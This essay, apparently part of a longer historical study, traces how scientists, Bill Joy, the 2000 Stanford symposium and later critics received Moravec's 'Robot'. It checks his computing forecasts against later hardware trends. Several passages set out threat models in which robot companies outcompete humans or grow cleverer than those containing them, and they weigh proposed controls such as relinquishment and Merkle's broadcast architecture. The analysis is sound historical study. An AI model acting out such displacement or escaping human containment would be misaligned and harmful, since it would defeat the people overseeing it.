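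Searle seems to have underestimated this. He wrote that Deep Blue mattered no more to human chess than a steel robot that nobody could tackle would matter to human football. He was right about games, which people watch partly because other people are playing. Most work is different, because customers seldom care who did it. The Turing test is also more useful here than McGinn allowed, since a machine that can pass for a person in conversation can do many jobs that consist of conversation. After some people had concluded that language models pass the test, Rapaport (2026) argued that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent, which is probably true for an employer.

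Searle later applied his argument to the danger from machines when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that might escape human control, for The New York Review of Books in 2014. He argued that a machine without consciousness has no real motives, and so cannot set out to destroy anybody. But by his own account, Deep Blue beat Kasparov without wanting to win. In Moravec's scenario, a robot company shaped by competition to seize resources could likewise do as much damage as one that wanted them.

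The objections do matter to whether succession is desirable because, as Penrose had warned, machines that feel nothing would leave a world without consciousness. Moravec could have answered that the robots would be conscious, but his Platonism weakens that reply. If rocks already contain every possible mind, building robots doesn't change which minds exist. Holt asked why anyone should turn the universe into mind "if it already is mind", and Moravec did not answer him in his letters.

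## What scientists and engineers said of Robot, 1999 to 2000

Reviewers writing for scientists and engineers paid less attention to consciousness than the philosophers did, and more to whether Moravec's forecasts were credible. John Casti, a mathematician at the Santa Fe Institute, accepted the forecasts almost entirely in his joint review of Moravec and Kurzweil for *Nature* in February 1999. Bonnie Holte Bennett (1999) wrote a two-page review of *Robot* for *AI Magazine*. James Case, an independent consultant in Baltimore, found little in the history of artificial intelligence to support Moravec but thought his argument worth pondering, in a review for *SIAM News* titled *Progress in Robotics* (2000).

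### One more MIPS every day

Casti began with the estimate that about 99 percent of the species that have ever lived are extinct. He thought humans would soon lose their place as the leading intellectual force on Earth because of what Kurzweil called the law of accelerating returns, by which each advance in an evolving technology shortens the wait for the next. Casti wrote that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely".

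His example was that computers had taken ninety years to reach their first MIPS and now gained another every day. This sounds like proof of acceleration, but steady doubling has the same effect. If computing power *P* doubles every *T* years, it grows at the rate

dP/dt = P × ln 2 ÷ T.

A good computer in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS. With a doubling time of one year, speed at that point is growing by about 350 MIPS a year, or roughly one a day. The wait for one more MIPS gets shorter even if the doubling time never changes. Moravec had better evidence of acceleration, since his chart showed the doubling time falling from two years to one, but he could not know that it would stay at one year.

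Casti knew that engineers would eventually be unable to shrink chip parts further. He repeated Kurzweil's answer, that they would stack circuits in three dimensions and then turn to DNA and quantum computing, and added only "So goes Kurzweil's argument, anyway." Moravec expected humanlike robots to arrive without such exotic machines.

Casti raised none of the five objections, and he did not ask whether a person transferred into a robot would still be the same person. He recognized that readers might see living forever in a robot as either a nightmare or a utopian fantasy, and he let them decide. He called the two books a "blueprint for how to shove *Homo sapiens* off centre-stage" and recommended both.

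### A byte for every synapse

To get a date from a growth curve, Moravec also needed a target, which he worked out from the retina as 100 million MIPS. Case left out the retina and described another calculation from the same chapter, which starts from the brain's memory.

Moravec had noticed that computers usually have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. At that ratio, a machine takes about a second to run through its whole memory. He illustrated this with early Macintosh computers, all of which ran at half a MIPS.

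| Model | Memory (megabytes) | Time to run through memory | Moravec's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Macintosh | 1/8 | 0.25 seconds | Very fast |
| "Fat Mac" | 1/2 | 1 second | Tolerable with larger programs |
| Mac Plus | 1 | 2 seconds | Almost slow |
| Mac Classic | 4 | 8 seconds | Intolerably slow |

Customers kept the ratio steady by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or on memory. Moravec then applied the ratio to the brain, assuming that most of its memory is in the synapses, the junctions between neurons:

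100 trillion synapses × 1 byte = 100 million megabytes

100 million megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per MIPS = 100 million MIPS.

Case concluded from Moravec's chart of what $1,000 would buy that this much computing power should be available in about 2020. For that to happen, Moore's law, the regular shrinking of chip components, would have to last a little beyond its expected end in 2012.

Some of these numbers rest on measurement. Anatomists have counted synapses in samples of tissue, so 100 trillion is a reasonable round figure, and ordinary computers do have the ratio of memory to speed that Moravec used. But he assumed that each synapse holds a byte. He knew that a synapse can be in several distinguishable states and wrote, "lets say one byte's worth". He also assumed that brains follow the same ratio as computers, though computer buyers had settled on it for their own convenience. He pointed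 out that even some machines depart from it, since video processors have far more speed for their memory and time-lapse security cameras have far less. The date also assumes that prices would keep falling as before.

If each synapse stores a bit instead of a byte, the same calculation gives 12.5 million MIPS, close to the estimate in *Mind Children*. Moravec could therefore have used the brain's memory to support the estimate in either book. In Case's summary, the brain's speed seems to follow from its memory, but Moravec offered the result only as a check, writing that it "agrees with our earlier estimate". The agreement is weak evidence because he was free to choose a byte rather than a bit.

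In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an online discussion of the article behind the chapter, Anders Sandberg accepted a byte per synapse but calculated the brain's speed from its signals. He estimated that the cortex has about 100 million columns of neurons joined by 100 trillion links, each carrying about 100 signals per second. At one instruction per signal, a computer would need 10 billion MIPS to match the brain, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

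A hundredfold error would have moved Moravec's date by less than seven years, though, if computing power doubled every year. The forecast depended much more on whether the doubling would continue and whether computing power was what engineers lacked.

### Whether speed was the obstacle

Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, wrote in the 1998 peer commentary that Moravec's emphasis on computer speed surprised him. Speed was one necessary condition, he argued, and the proper structure of an intelligent machine was another. This is an objection to Moravec's timing, and it does not contradict Casti. Casti was answering the question of when people would be able to buy a given amount of computing power, while Duch wanted to know what else they would need. Someone can accept every point on Moravec's curve and still have no date for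 a humanlike machine, because

arrival of the machine = the later of (hardware ready, software ready).

If the hardware is ready in 2020 and the software in 2090, the machine arrives in 2090. To answer Duch, Casti needed to show that software was improving about as predictably as hardware, and he offered no evidence of that.

Moravec answered that researchers progressed about as fast as their computers improved, so the software would be ready soon after the hardware. The economist Robin Hanson had questioned this in the same discussion, pointing out that Moravec's examples came from chess and from programs that recognize images, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there depended on faster computers, and had chosen problems where they thought it depended on how much a program knew. Progress in chess was therefore poor evidence that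 faster computers would produce common sense.

Duch gave the example of the "fifth generation" project, which had promoted its machines by how many logical inferences they would make per second, and wrote that "not much came out of it". Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he estimated that computers fell short by a factor of a hundred million. His reply shows that a machine needs enough hardware, which Duch had already granted.

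Hanson pressed Moravec on whether it would then make sense to fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked out a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer and the computing power they can afford doubles every year. After twenty years, each will have 100 million MIPS. If their employer fires seven-eighths of them and gives the rest eight times as much computing power each, they will reach that level three years sooner. But 125 people would then have to make all the discoveries expected of 1,000. Moravec thought that a team of ten could not possibly manage it, because the work involved too much trial and error.

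Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed and the cost of each. Moravec had calculated when the hardware would be ready and assumed that researchers would finish the software by then. But Moravec agreed that enough hardware would not produce a humanlike machine by itself. He admitted that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion instructions per second, his figure for a human brain, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore".

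In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec explained why he expected the software to keep up with the hardware. Evolution had built the human brain in small steps, and each ancestor had been good enough to survive. Robot companies could do the same with a series of products, each good enough to sell, and "no great intellectual leaps should be required".

He also explained that the hardware a machine needs depends on how its software is written. Simulating every neuron would take enormous computing power but much less insight into how the brain works. A more abstract program could run on an existing computer, but writing it might take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses". His figure of 100 million MIPS was for an approach between the two. This strengthens Duch's objection, because nobody can know how much hardware is needed without knowing what the software will be like.

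### Workers nobody would hire

Case was most impressed by a less ambitious forecast. He thought robots would soon run factories without people, and that they did not have to write beautiful sonnets to do it. Within Moravec's forty years, he wrote, most human laborers would probably be "unemployable at any wage". He considered Moravec one of the very few people who saw this coming, and thought that was reason enough to read the book.

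Moravec and Case disagreed about which jobs would go first. Moravec compared the workforce to a triangle with low-paid jobs along its broad base, and expected robots to push people upward from the bottom and finally out at the top. Case replied that automation was then removing the middle jobs of skilled production workers and managers, leaving jobs that were too complex for a machine and jobs that paid too little to be worth automating. Companies sold AI for writing and programming before robots could do most cleaning and repair work, which fits Case's account better than Moravec's.

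Case also expected poor countries to lose their only advantage, cheap labor, as companies moved their factories back to be near their customers. This is a serious problem for Moravec's plan to tax robot companies and pay everyone a pension, because countries that lost their factories would have no robot companies to tax. Moravec's model for a life of leisure was the oil states of the Persian Gulf, where foreign workers do most of the labor and citizens retire early. Case noted that such societies face a threat from poorer, less contented neighbors, but he did not object to the plan itself.

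Case's own objection, a mild one, was to Moravec's timing. He described a robot that lost its job after a month because it fell down a staircase in a marked "no robot zone", and said Moravec still insisted that reliable robots were coming soon. Moravec had observed that long-range technical forecasts are usually too cautious, and Case suspected that he had avoided this mistake "with room to spare". Case did not raise the other four objections. He found Kasparov's description of Deep Blue as a devious opponent more persuasive than Moravec's replies to people who deny that machines can think.

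Epstein (1999) reviewed *Robot* in *How hiring*, for the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, and was more troubled. He asked about the ethics of robotics research, whether robots would demoralize people, and whether a robot could ever be sentient.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. He recalled in 2004 that in the 1980s he had expected a $10,000 computer to carry out 10 trillion instructions per second by about 2020 or 2030. Virginia Tech reached this speed in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. The Foresight Institute (2009) reported that a graphics processor costing roughly $500 could do a couple of trillion calculations per second. Five of them would have matched Moravec's figure for about $2,500, more than ten years early.

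The target in *Robot* was ten times higher and the price ten times lower. Moravec wrote in 2004 that a $1,000 computer would reach it by about 2030. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, gives the best available performance as 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar, for a Google chip released in 2024. If one calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as sixteen bit-operations, $1,000 buys

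3,600,000,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 16 = 225 trillion calculations per second,

more than twice what Moravec thought a human brain was worth. The comparison flatters him somewhat. A chip is only part of a computer, and AI chips reach such speeds only on the repetitive arithmetic that neural networks use. Still, detecting edges in an image, the task on which he based his estimate, is repetitive arithmetic too.

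Computing power kept growing exponentially, but more slowly than the rate that had impressed Casti, and its doubling time stopped getting shorter. Epoch AI found that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year, doubling every 21 months, whereas Moravec reported a doubling every year for the 1990s. Its earlier study of graphics processors, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, gave a doubling time of 2.46 years.

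Engineers still reached Moravec's target early, partly because they moved the work to specialized chips. In the 1998 discussion, Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, had proposed adding cheap programmable chips to an ordinary desktop machine, objecting that Moravec considered only general-purpose computers. Moravec answered that the advantage of special hardware "may be fleeting", since ordinary processors usually caught up, although they later failed to do so for AI.

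### Robots that stayed vacuum cleaners

Moravec's forecasts for robots were much less accurate. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he predicted that by 2010 robots as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, and that they would need only 5,000 MIPS. In *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he gave a date of about 2020 for such robots. Such robots had not arrived by either date, and slow computers were not the reason. By 2008, when Scientific American published an updated *Rise of the Robots*, a few high-end desktop computers had reached 50,000 MIPS, ten times what he thought the robots needed.

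Moravec was right about one prediction, a small robot vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, recharge itself and empty its dust into a larger container. He expected these machines to lead to models with arms for dusting and picking things up, and then to robots that could do almost any simple chore. Customers bought millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but most of the later models were still vacuum cleaners. Moravec had counted on sales to fund new abilities, much as survival had favored them in evolution, but a company can keep selling a successful product without adding them.

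Companies began to offer more general robots only in the mid-2020s. In October 2025, 1X started taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and planned to have people operate it remotely for chores it had not learned. That year the robot maker Figure had humanoids loading metal parts in a BMW factory in South Carolina, a single repeated task of the kind that industrial robots had done for decades. Moravec's date for robots with human intellectual abilities, 2040, is still in the future.

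In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec had proposed a test of his own theory. He wrote that if faster computers were not enough, people would one day find skills that robots could not master even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. Scientists would then have to discover what ability brains have and computers lack. A robot that needs a human operator for unfamiliar housework, when $1,000 buys the computing power he estimated for a human brain, seems to meet the first condition. It is good evidence that hardware did not determine how fast robots improved, but it does not show that computers lack some basic ability, because the robots may simply not have had enough training.

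### What the software needed

In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec predicted that reasoning programs would become more useful but would not acquire broad verbal common sense in the coming decades. He expected robots to develop perception and movement first and reasoning last. Instead, computers could write essays and, by 2026, settle old mathematical problems, while robots were still learning to do housework.

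He was right about the reasoning programs he had in mind, whose rules people write by hand. The programs that succeeded learned from examples, and Moravec had described the method quite well in the third chapter of *Robot*. Large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, would process huge sets of training examples. The factory would then copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now train language models in roughly this way, though Moravec expected the method to produce robots.

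The history of these models partly supports both Moravec and Duch. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that researchers might have found the necessary ideas sooner with more computing power and data, because impressive results would have shown them which ideas were promising and attracted people and money. If so, Moravec was right that slow computers also held back the software.

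But his curve left out improvements in software, which greatly reduced the computing power that programs needed. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) calls hardware "only part of the story" for this reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how much better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and they come to a factor of roughly three or four each year. At a factor of three, the requirement falls 243-fold in five years, while the computing power that a dollar buys grows about sevenfold at Epoch AI's rate.

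Even these estimates do not show when the software will be developed. Researchers can measure how much less computation a program needs to do something that an earlier program could already do, but they cannot use this to predict when a program will first do something new.

Hanson had asked whether AI needed faster computers or more knowledge, and Moravec answered that it needed "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". This was correct for language models, which acquired their knowledge when companies used enormous computing power to process text people had already written. Nobody had made a comparable record of how hands load a dishwasher, which is probably one reason robots fell behind.

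## How danger became the subject in 2000

In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy. He was a founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had helped write the Java programming language. Joy thought Moravec was probably right about what robots would be able to do, so he wanted people to stop before they built them.

Joy's *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000) is the text of a short talk he gave the previous October, when he joined the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He pointed out that the people promoting these technologies described the dangers alongside the benefits, and named Moravec as one of them. In the talk he asked only for a discussion of what people wanted to become, but later, in *Wired*, he asked them to give up some kinds of research.

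### What Joy took from *Robot*

Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil and Searle in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted a warning that people might come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off would be suicide. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, then turned the page and found that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's mail bombs had killed three people and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter.

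He came across *Robot* at about the same time and thought it gave surprising support to Kaczynski's argument. The main passage he quoted is about South America, which was once an island with its own marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. After a land bridge joined it to North America, slightly more efficient northern mammals wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot companies would compete for matter, energy and space, and drive prices so high that humans could not afford to live.

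The animal history is more complicated than that, since opossums from the south spread north and still live there. But the economic argument doesn't depend on this history or require the robots to be hostile. If a robot company could earn a thousand times as much by putting a power station on a field that feeds one family, the family couldn't match the rent the company could pay.

In *Robot* this passage leads up to Moravec's plan for taxes and pensions, which he thought could support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Joy quoted the plan too, but still called the whole scenario "a textbook dystopia". He also pointed to Moravec's remarks that humanity's main job in the new century would be to keep the robot industries cooperative by passing laws that made them "nice", and that a human who became an unbounded superintelligent robot could be seriously dangerous. Joy did not explain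 why the taxes would fail, but he hardly needed to, because Moravec himself expected the protected life on Earth to end eventually.

Joy's case against robots went roughly like this:

1. By about 2030, people will be able to mass-produce computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which is enough for a robot as intelligent as a human.
2. An intelligent robot could make improved copies of itself, so it is only a small step from one such robot to a robot species.
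3. The new species would outcompete humans, as Moravec described.
4. People could not escape by moving their minds into machines, because the result would probably not be the same person, or human at all.
5. Nobody could build a reliable defense in time, so people should not develop the machines.

The hardware forecast in the first step leaves some room for error. Moravec was then working with computers of about 1,000 MIPS, and a millionfold improvement would give a billion MIPS, ten times his estimate for the human brain. Joy also assumed slower progress than Moravec did. A millionfold improvement in thirty years requires about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months, while Moravec had reported one every year. But Joy relied on Moravec and Kurzweil for the claim that fast computers would lead to intelligent robots. If they were wrong about software, the robots would come much later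 or not at all, and this part of the warning would lose its urgency.

The rest of Joy's essay does not depend on Moravec's work. Joy was at least as worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as about robots. These technologies would let a small group build something that copied itself, such as an artificial plague, without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 percent.

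Joy disagreed completely with Moravec about mind transfer. He doubted that people who had downloaded themselves would still be themselves, and wrote that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He gave this question only a few sentences, but it led him to object to succession as undesirable as well as dangerous. He accepted the predicted timing and did not argue that thinking machines were impossible. He did not discuss whether they would be conscious, and his argument does not depend on it, since a company can outbid a farmer without feeling anything.

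Joy called his remedy *relinquishment*, which meant limiting the development of dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was arms control. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries, and an international ban followed in 1972. Joy wanted inspections like those for weapons, and an oath for scientists and engineers like the one doctors take. The biological weapons ban is a mixed precedent, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons program for nearly two decades. An AI program is also easier to hide than a biological weapons factory.

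### The Stanford symposium

Soon after the essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University on April 1 called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy spoke. So did John Holland and John Koza, who had pioneered programs that improve by a kind of evolution, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, the *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, and Frank Drake, an astronomer who listened for signals from other civilizations. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's report, puts the audience at 700 to 800. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called it the best debate on machine intelligence "seen in academia in years".

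Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel by not inviting anyone who thought that intelligence needs a biological brain. According to Ceptual Institute, he wanted to know who "we" would be in 2093 or 2493, not to debate whether machines could be conscious. The speakers therefore argued about timing and danger, and nobody raised the feasibility objection that had occupied McGinn and Searle.

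Holland thought Kurzweil and Moravec were far too optimistic about timing. He said that scientists understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades. Moravec had told an interviewer in 1998 that fusion seemed only ten years away. Koza had found that evolving a program to do what a brain does in about a second took around 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary computer. His figure counts the operations needed to find the program, so it can't be compared directly with Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions to run a second of the brain's work. Kurzweil pointed out that once one machine has learned a skill, people can copy it to any number of others.

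Somebody asked whether people a century later, who knew how to write an intelligent program, could run it on a computer from 2000. Moravec and Kurzweil both seemed to say no, because those machines had too little memory and speed. Lack of memory is a real obstacle, but lack of speed should only make the program slow. By Moravec's own figures, a 1,000 MIPS machine with enough memory would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, for one second of human thought. That would be too slow to sell, but it would show that the program worked.

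Kelly answered the title question of The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* with a flat no. He expected machines to fill many specialized niches, as the calculator had, without any one of them replacing people completely. In the piece, he recalled going through the question word by word from the end and counting long periods in generations of 25 years, which put 2100 only four generations away.

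The speakers divided differently over danger than over timing. Koza doubted that intelligent machines were close, yet he supported Joy. Moravec thought they were coming within decades, yet he sided with Merkle against Joy. This makes sense because Joy spoke mostly about germs that a disturbed person might engineer in a basement, and people can fear those without believing in intelligent robots.

Moravec spoke after Joy and first answered him. According to organism.earth's transcript, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he attributed the worry largely to fear of change and compared it to the concerns Alfred Nobel must have had about dynamite. Anyone can learn to make a fertilizer bomb from a book, he said, but societies have developed ways of coping, much as animals evolved immune systems once other organisms began to eat them. He said an engineered disease might do considerable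 damage, but the world would then mobilize a thousand times as many people against it as had created it. He added that nanotechnology could counter biotechnology, that "robotics can evade both", and that people could also escape disease by downloading themselves and ceasing to be biological.

The comparison with an immune system is reasonable for most diseases, though it assumes that the attack leaves enough people alive to respond. Joy had already objected in *Wired* that a defensive system powerful enough to stop runaway nanotechnology might attack the living world it was supposed to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. The comparison is much weaker for robots. A thousand doctors can beat one terrorist because they are about as clever as he is, but the machines Moravec predicted would be far cleverer than the people trying to contain them. Moravec did not discuss that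 case at Stanford, although it was the one in his book that had alarmed Joy.

Joy thought the new technologies were dangerous because small groups could develop them without special materials. Moravec agreed that small groups could do this, and concluded that the chance of stopping the technologies was "essentially zero". He thought competition made stopping them even less likely, since a company that improved a process slightly would grow at the expense of one that did not. He quoted a slogan from American industry in the 1980s, "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." All of this may be true, but it is only an argument against relinquishment, since a technology that nobody can stop could still be disastrous.

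Moravec spent the rest of his time on robots that cleaned floors. He rated a 1,000 MIPS computer as about equal to a guppy. Research robots that navigated hallways with flat maps got lost or stuck about once a day, and he hoped that three-dimensional maps would let them run for months between failures. The contrast with the symposium's title probably reassured some listeners, but it shouldn't have reassured those who accepted his schedule, in which robots went from the intelligence of a lizard to that of a human in thirty or forty years.

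Merkle had a more direct answer to Joy about nanotechnology. He proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines would not carry a full set of instructions and would have to receive them from outside, so people could stop the machines by ending the broadcast. A hostile broadcaster might still send bad instructions. Merkle also argued that if responsible people held back, someone with worse intentions would develop nanotechnology first. According to Ceptual Institute, Merkle avoided giving a clear reply when Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive.

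Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read a fake press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on hardware and software. The audience laughed. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that unrestricted development of everything was probably naive and that some caution was wise.

### Replies to Joy

Some people objected to the essay before reading it, or before most readers could. Max More reported in March that Charles Platt was using a private mailing list that included Joy to criticize *Wired* for publishing it. Platt had pressed Moravec about rogue robot companies in an article for the same magazine, so he can't have thought the subject was silly.

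More led the Extropy Institute, a group that wanted people to use technology to overcome aging, death and other human limits. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He wrote that six billion people would never agree to it, and that if only the conscientious ones did, they would leave the most powerful tools to the most dangerous people. He accused Joy of reasoning like Pascal, who argued that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer gives up little and hell is forever. Such reasoning would support relinquishment only if it required little sacrifice and was likely to work. More thought it would fail and deny sick people their cures.

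He added that humanity already suffers a "serial extinction", since everyone ages and dies, and that delaying research would prolong it. Joy's critics were right to count deaths from aging, but those deaths are not equivalent to extinction, which would also end the children and societies that outlive individuals and rule out everyone who might have lived later.

More was not much of an ally for Moravec. He suggested that Joy had cited only Moravec on artificial intelligence "perhaps because Moravec's view is the most frightening available". He preferred Kurzweil's forecast, in which people gradually add machinery to themselves and so avoid becoming the machines' rivals. He also accepted that runaway superintelligence was a danger, and a larger one than genetic engineering. Moravec had reasons to doubt that merging would protect anyone. If competition favors whatever works best, a person who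 keeps a slow biological brain for sentimental reasons will lose to a machine without one. (More did make one mistake about the essay. He wrote that a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec had set Joy off, but the other man in the bar was Searle.)

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had ignored everything except technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home, and pessimists had predicted nuclear apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, treaties and worried neighbors then drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until about a year before Brown and Duguid wrote, when consumers began to boycott it.

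These examples are good evidence that people can effectively resist a technology, contrary to what Moravec told the Stanford audience. They are weaker evidence about robots that people like and want to buy. Nuclear plants and modified crops gave most consumers little noticeable benefit, while a robot that does the housework would give them a great deal. By the time anyone wanted to boycott the robot, other companies might depend on it.

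Brown and Duguid also thought worries about robots were premature. They accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating everything after the first step as trivial. Joy's claim that it is a small step from one robot to a robot species fits that description. Their other reason is much weaker now. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computers were nowhere near a five-year-old's command of language, but computers now learn language very well. They were more convincing when they credited Joy with a possible "self-unfulfilling" prophecy, one that helps people prevent what it predicts. Killheffer had hoped *Robot* would have the same effect.

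The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* also quotes him asking whether cars have been good or bad for society. He argued that if people can't decide that after more than fifty years, they can't decide in advance which technologies to give up. This is a fair point against confident bans, but it counts equally against confident permission, because a society that can't predict consequences has more reason to avoid experiments it could not undo.

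Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted the forecasts because of the state of software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge, he wrote that he saw no evidence that better hardware would overcome the problems of unwieldy programs without unforeseen intellectual achievements. He thought that if Moravec's and Kurzweil's scenarios were at all credible, the most important question about humanity's future was whether programs are unwieldy because of human error or by nature.

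Joy had also struggled with unreliable software all his career, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He expected the machines to arrive and then go wrong, because engineers overestimate their ability to design things. His objection concerns danger rather than timing, which was Lanier's concern. A program can be good enough to sell and still fail in ways its makers did not foresee.

By October the argument had reached Moravec's own university, Carnegie Mellon. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) describes a one-day conference there on what computers would do to the world by 2050. Most of the speakers expected machines to equal or surpass human reasoning, and they mainly disagreed about whether the machines would "do our bidding or destroy us instead". Joy, who took part through a recorded interview, asked whether people wanted to make a robotic intelligence greater than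 their own. Moravec described a robot that could get stuck under the leaf of a potted plant and predicted home robots by 2010.

Two speakers rejected the premise. Gelernter, the computer scientist whom Kaczynski had injured, argued that the mind does not relate to the brain as software does to a computer, because a program can move to another machine but one person's mind can't run on another's brain. He was objecting to the feasibility of mind transfer, but Moravec never proposed to run a mind on another person's brain; he wanted to build a simulation to fit the patient. Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of Joy's, Kurzweil's or Moravec's predictions would come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceeded human abilities, though companies have since spent many times that on artificial intelligence.

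### Why earlier reviewers seldom raised danger

Joy found his most alarming material in *Robot*, which had been on sale for more than a year. In an essay on *Robot* and rival books, Hofstadter remarked that serious readers had reason to notice such wild-sounding claims mainly because the authors were distinguished and serious publications had reviewed the books, often favorably. *Scientific American* had made *Robot* an "Editors' Choice". Hofstadter thought that McGinn, though skeptical about consciousness, had essentially taken the technical claims at face value in *The New York Times*.

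McGinn may have set those claims aside as outside his field. Even so, Hofstadter's observation makes it hard to explain the silence about danger by disbelief alone. Disbelief accounts for someone like Holt, who had grave doubts that humanlike robots would arrive by 2040 and so had no need to fear them. But Casti accepted the forecasts almost entirely and still raised no alarm, and Penrose was alarmed by software that evolved even though he denied that computers would ever truly understand anything.

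Moravec's description of robots as children probably did more to calm the reviewers who believed him. A caption with Casti's review in *Nature* described the robots as "our heirs, sharing our goals and values". Most parents hope their children will outlive them and do not expect their children to kill them. But human children grow attached to their parents because of evolution and years of shared life, whereas a robot company would have whatever dispositions helped it compete. Moravec himself was less soothing, writing in *Mind Children* of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Joy dropped the image of robots as children and was frightened, but Killheffer had also resisted it and had written more about loss than about harm.

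The philosophers asked whether a machine could have a mind, and a reader waiting for the answer can easily forget that a mindless machine may also be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times column about Kling's Indiana symposium on the end of humanity also paid little attention to danger, focusing on Searle and on what manufacturers would buy. A year later, Hofstadter kept consciousness off the agenda, and his panel argued about danger. The change of agenda may not explain the difference, because he had also invited Joy, whose essay had just appeared.

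Joy also had an advantage over the reviewers because he discussed Moravec's robots alongside engineered plagues, which readers already feared, in a magazine that had promoted technology for years. Brown and Duguid called the magazine's change of tone "an important and surprising moment". A reviewer with one page had to describe the book, judge the science and say whether it was worth buying. Several reviewers also enjoyed the book, and Moravec's pleasant, confident manner and his expectation that he would be replaced himself made him sound unthreatening.
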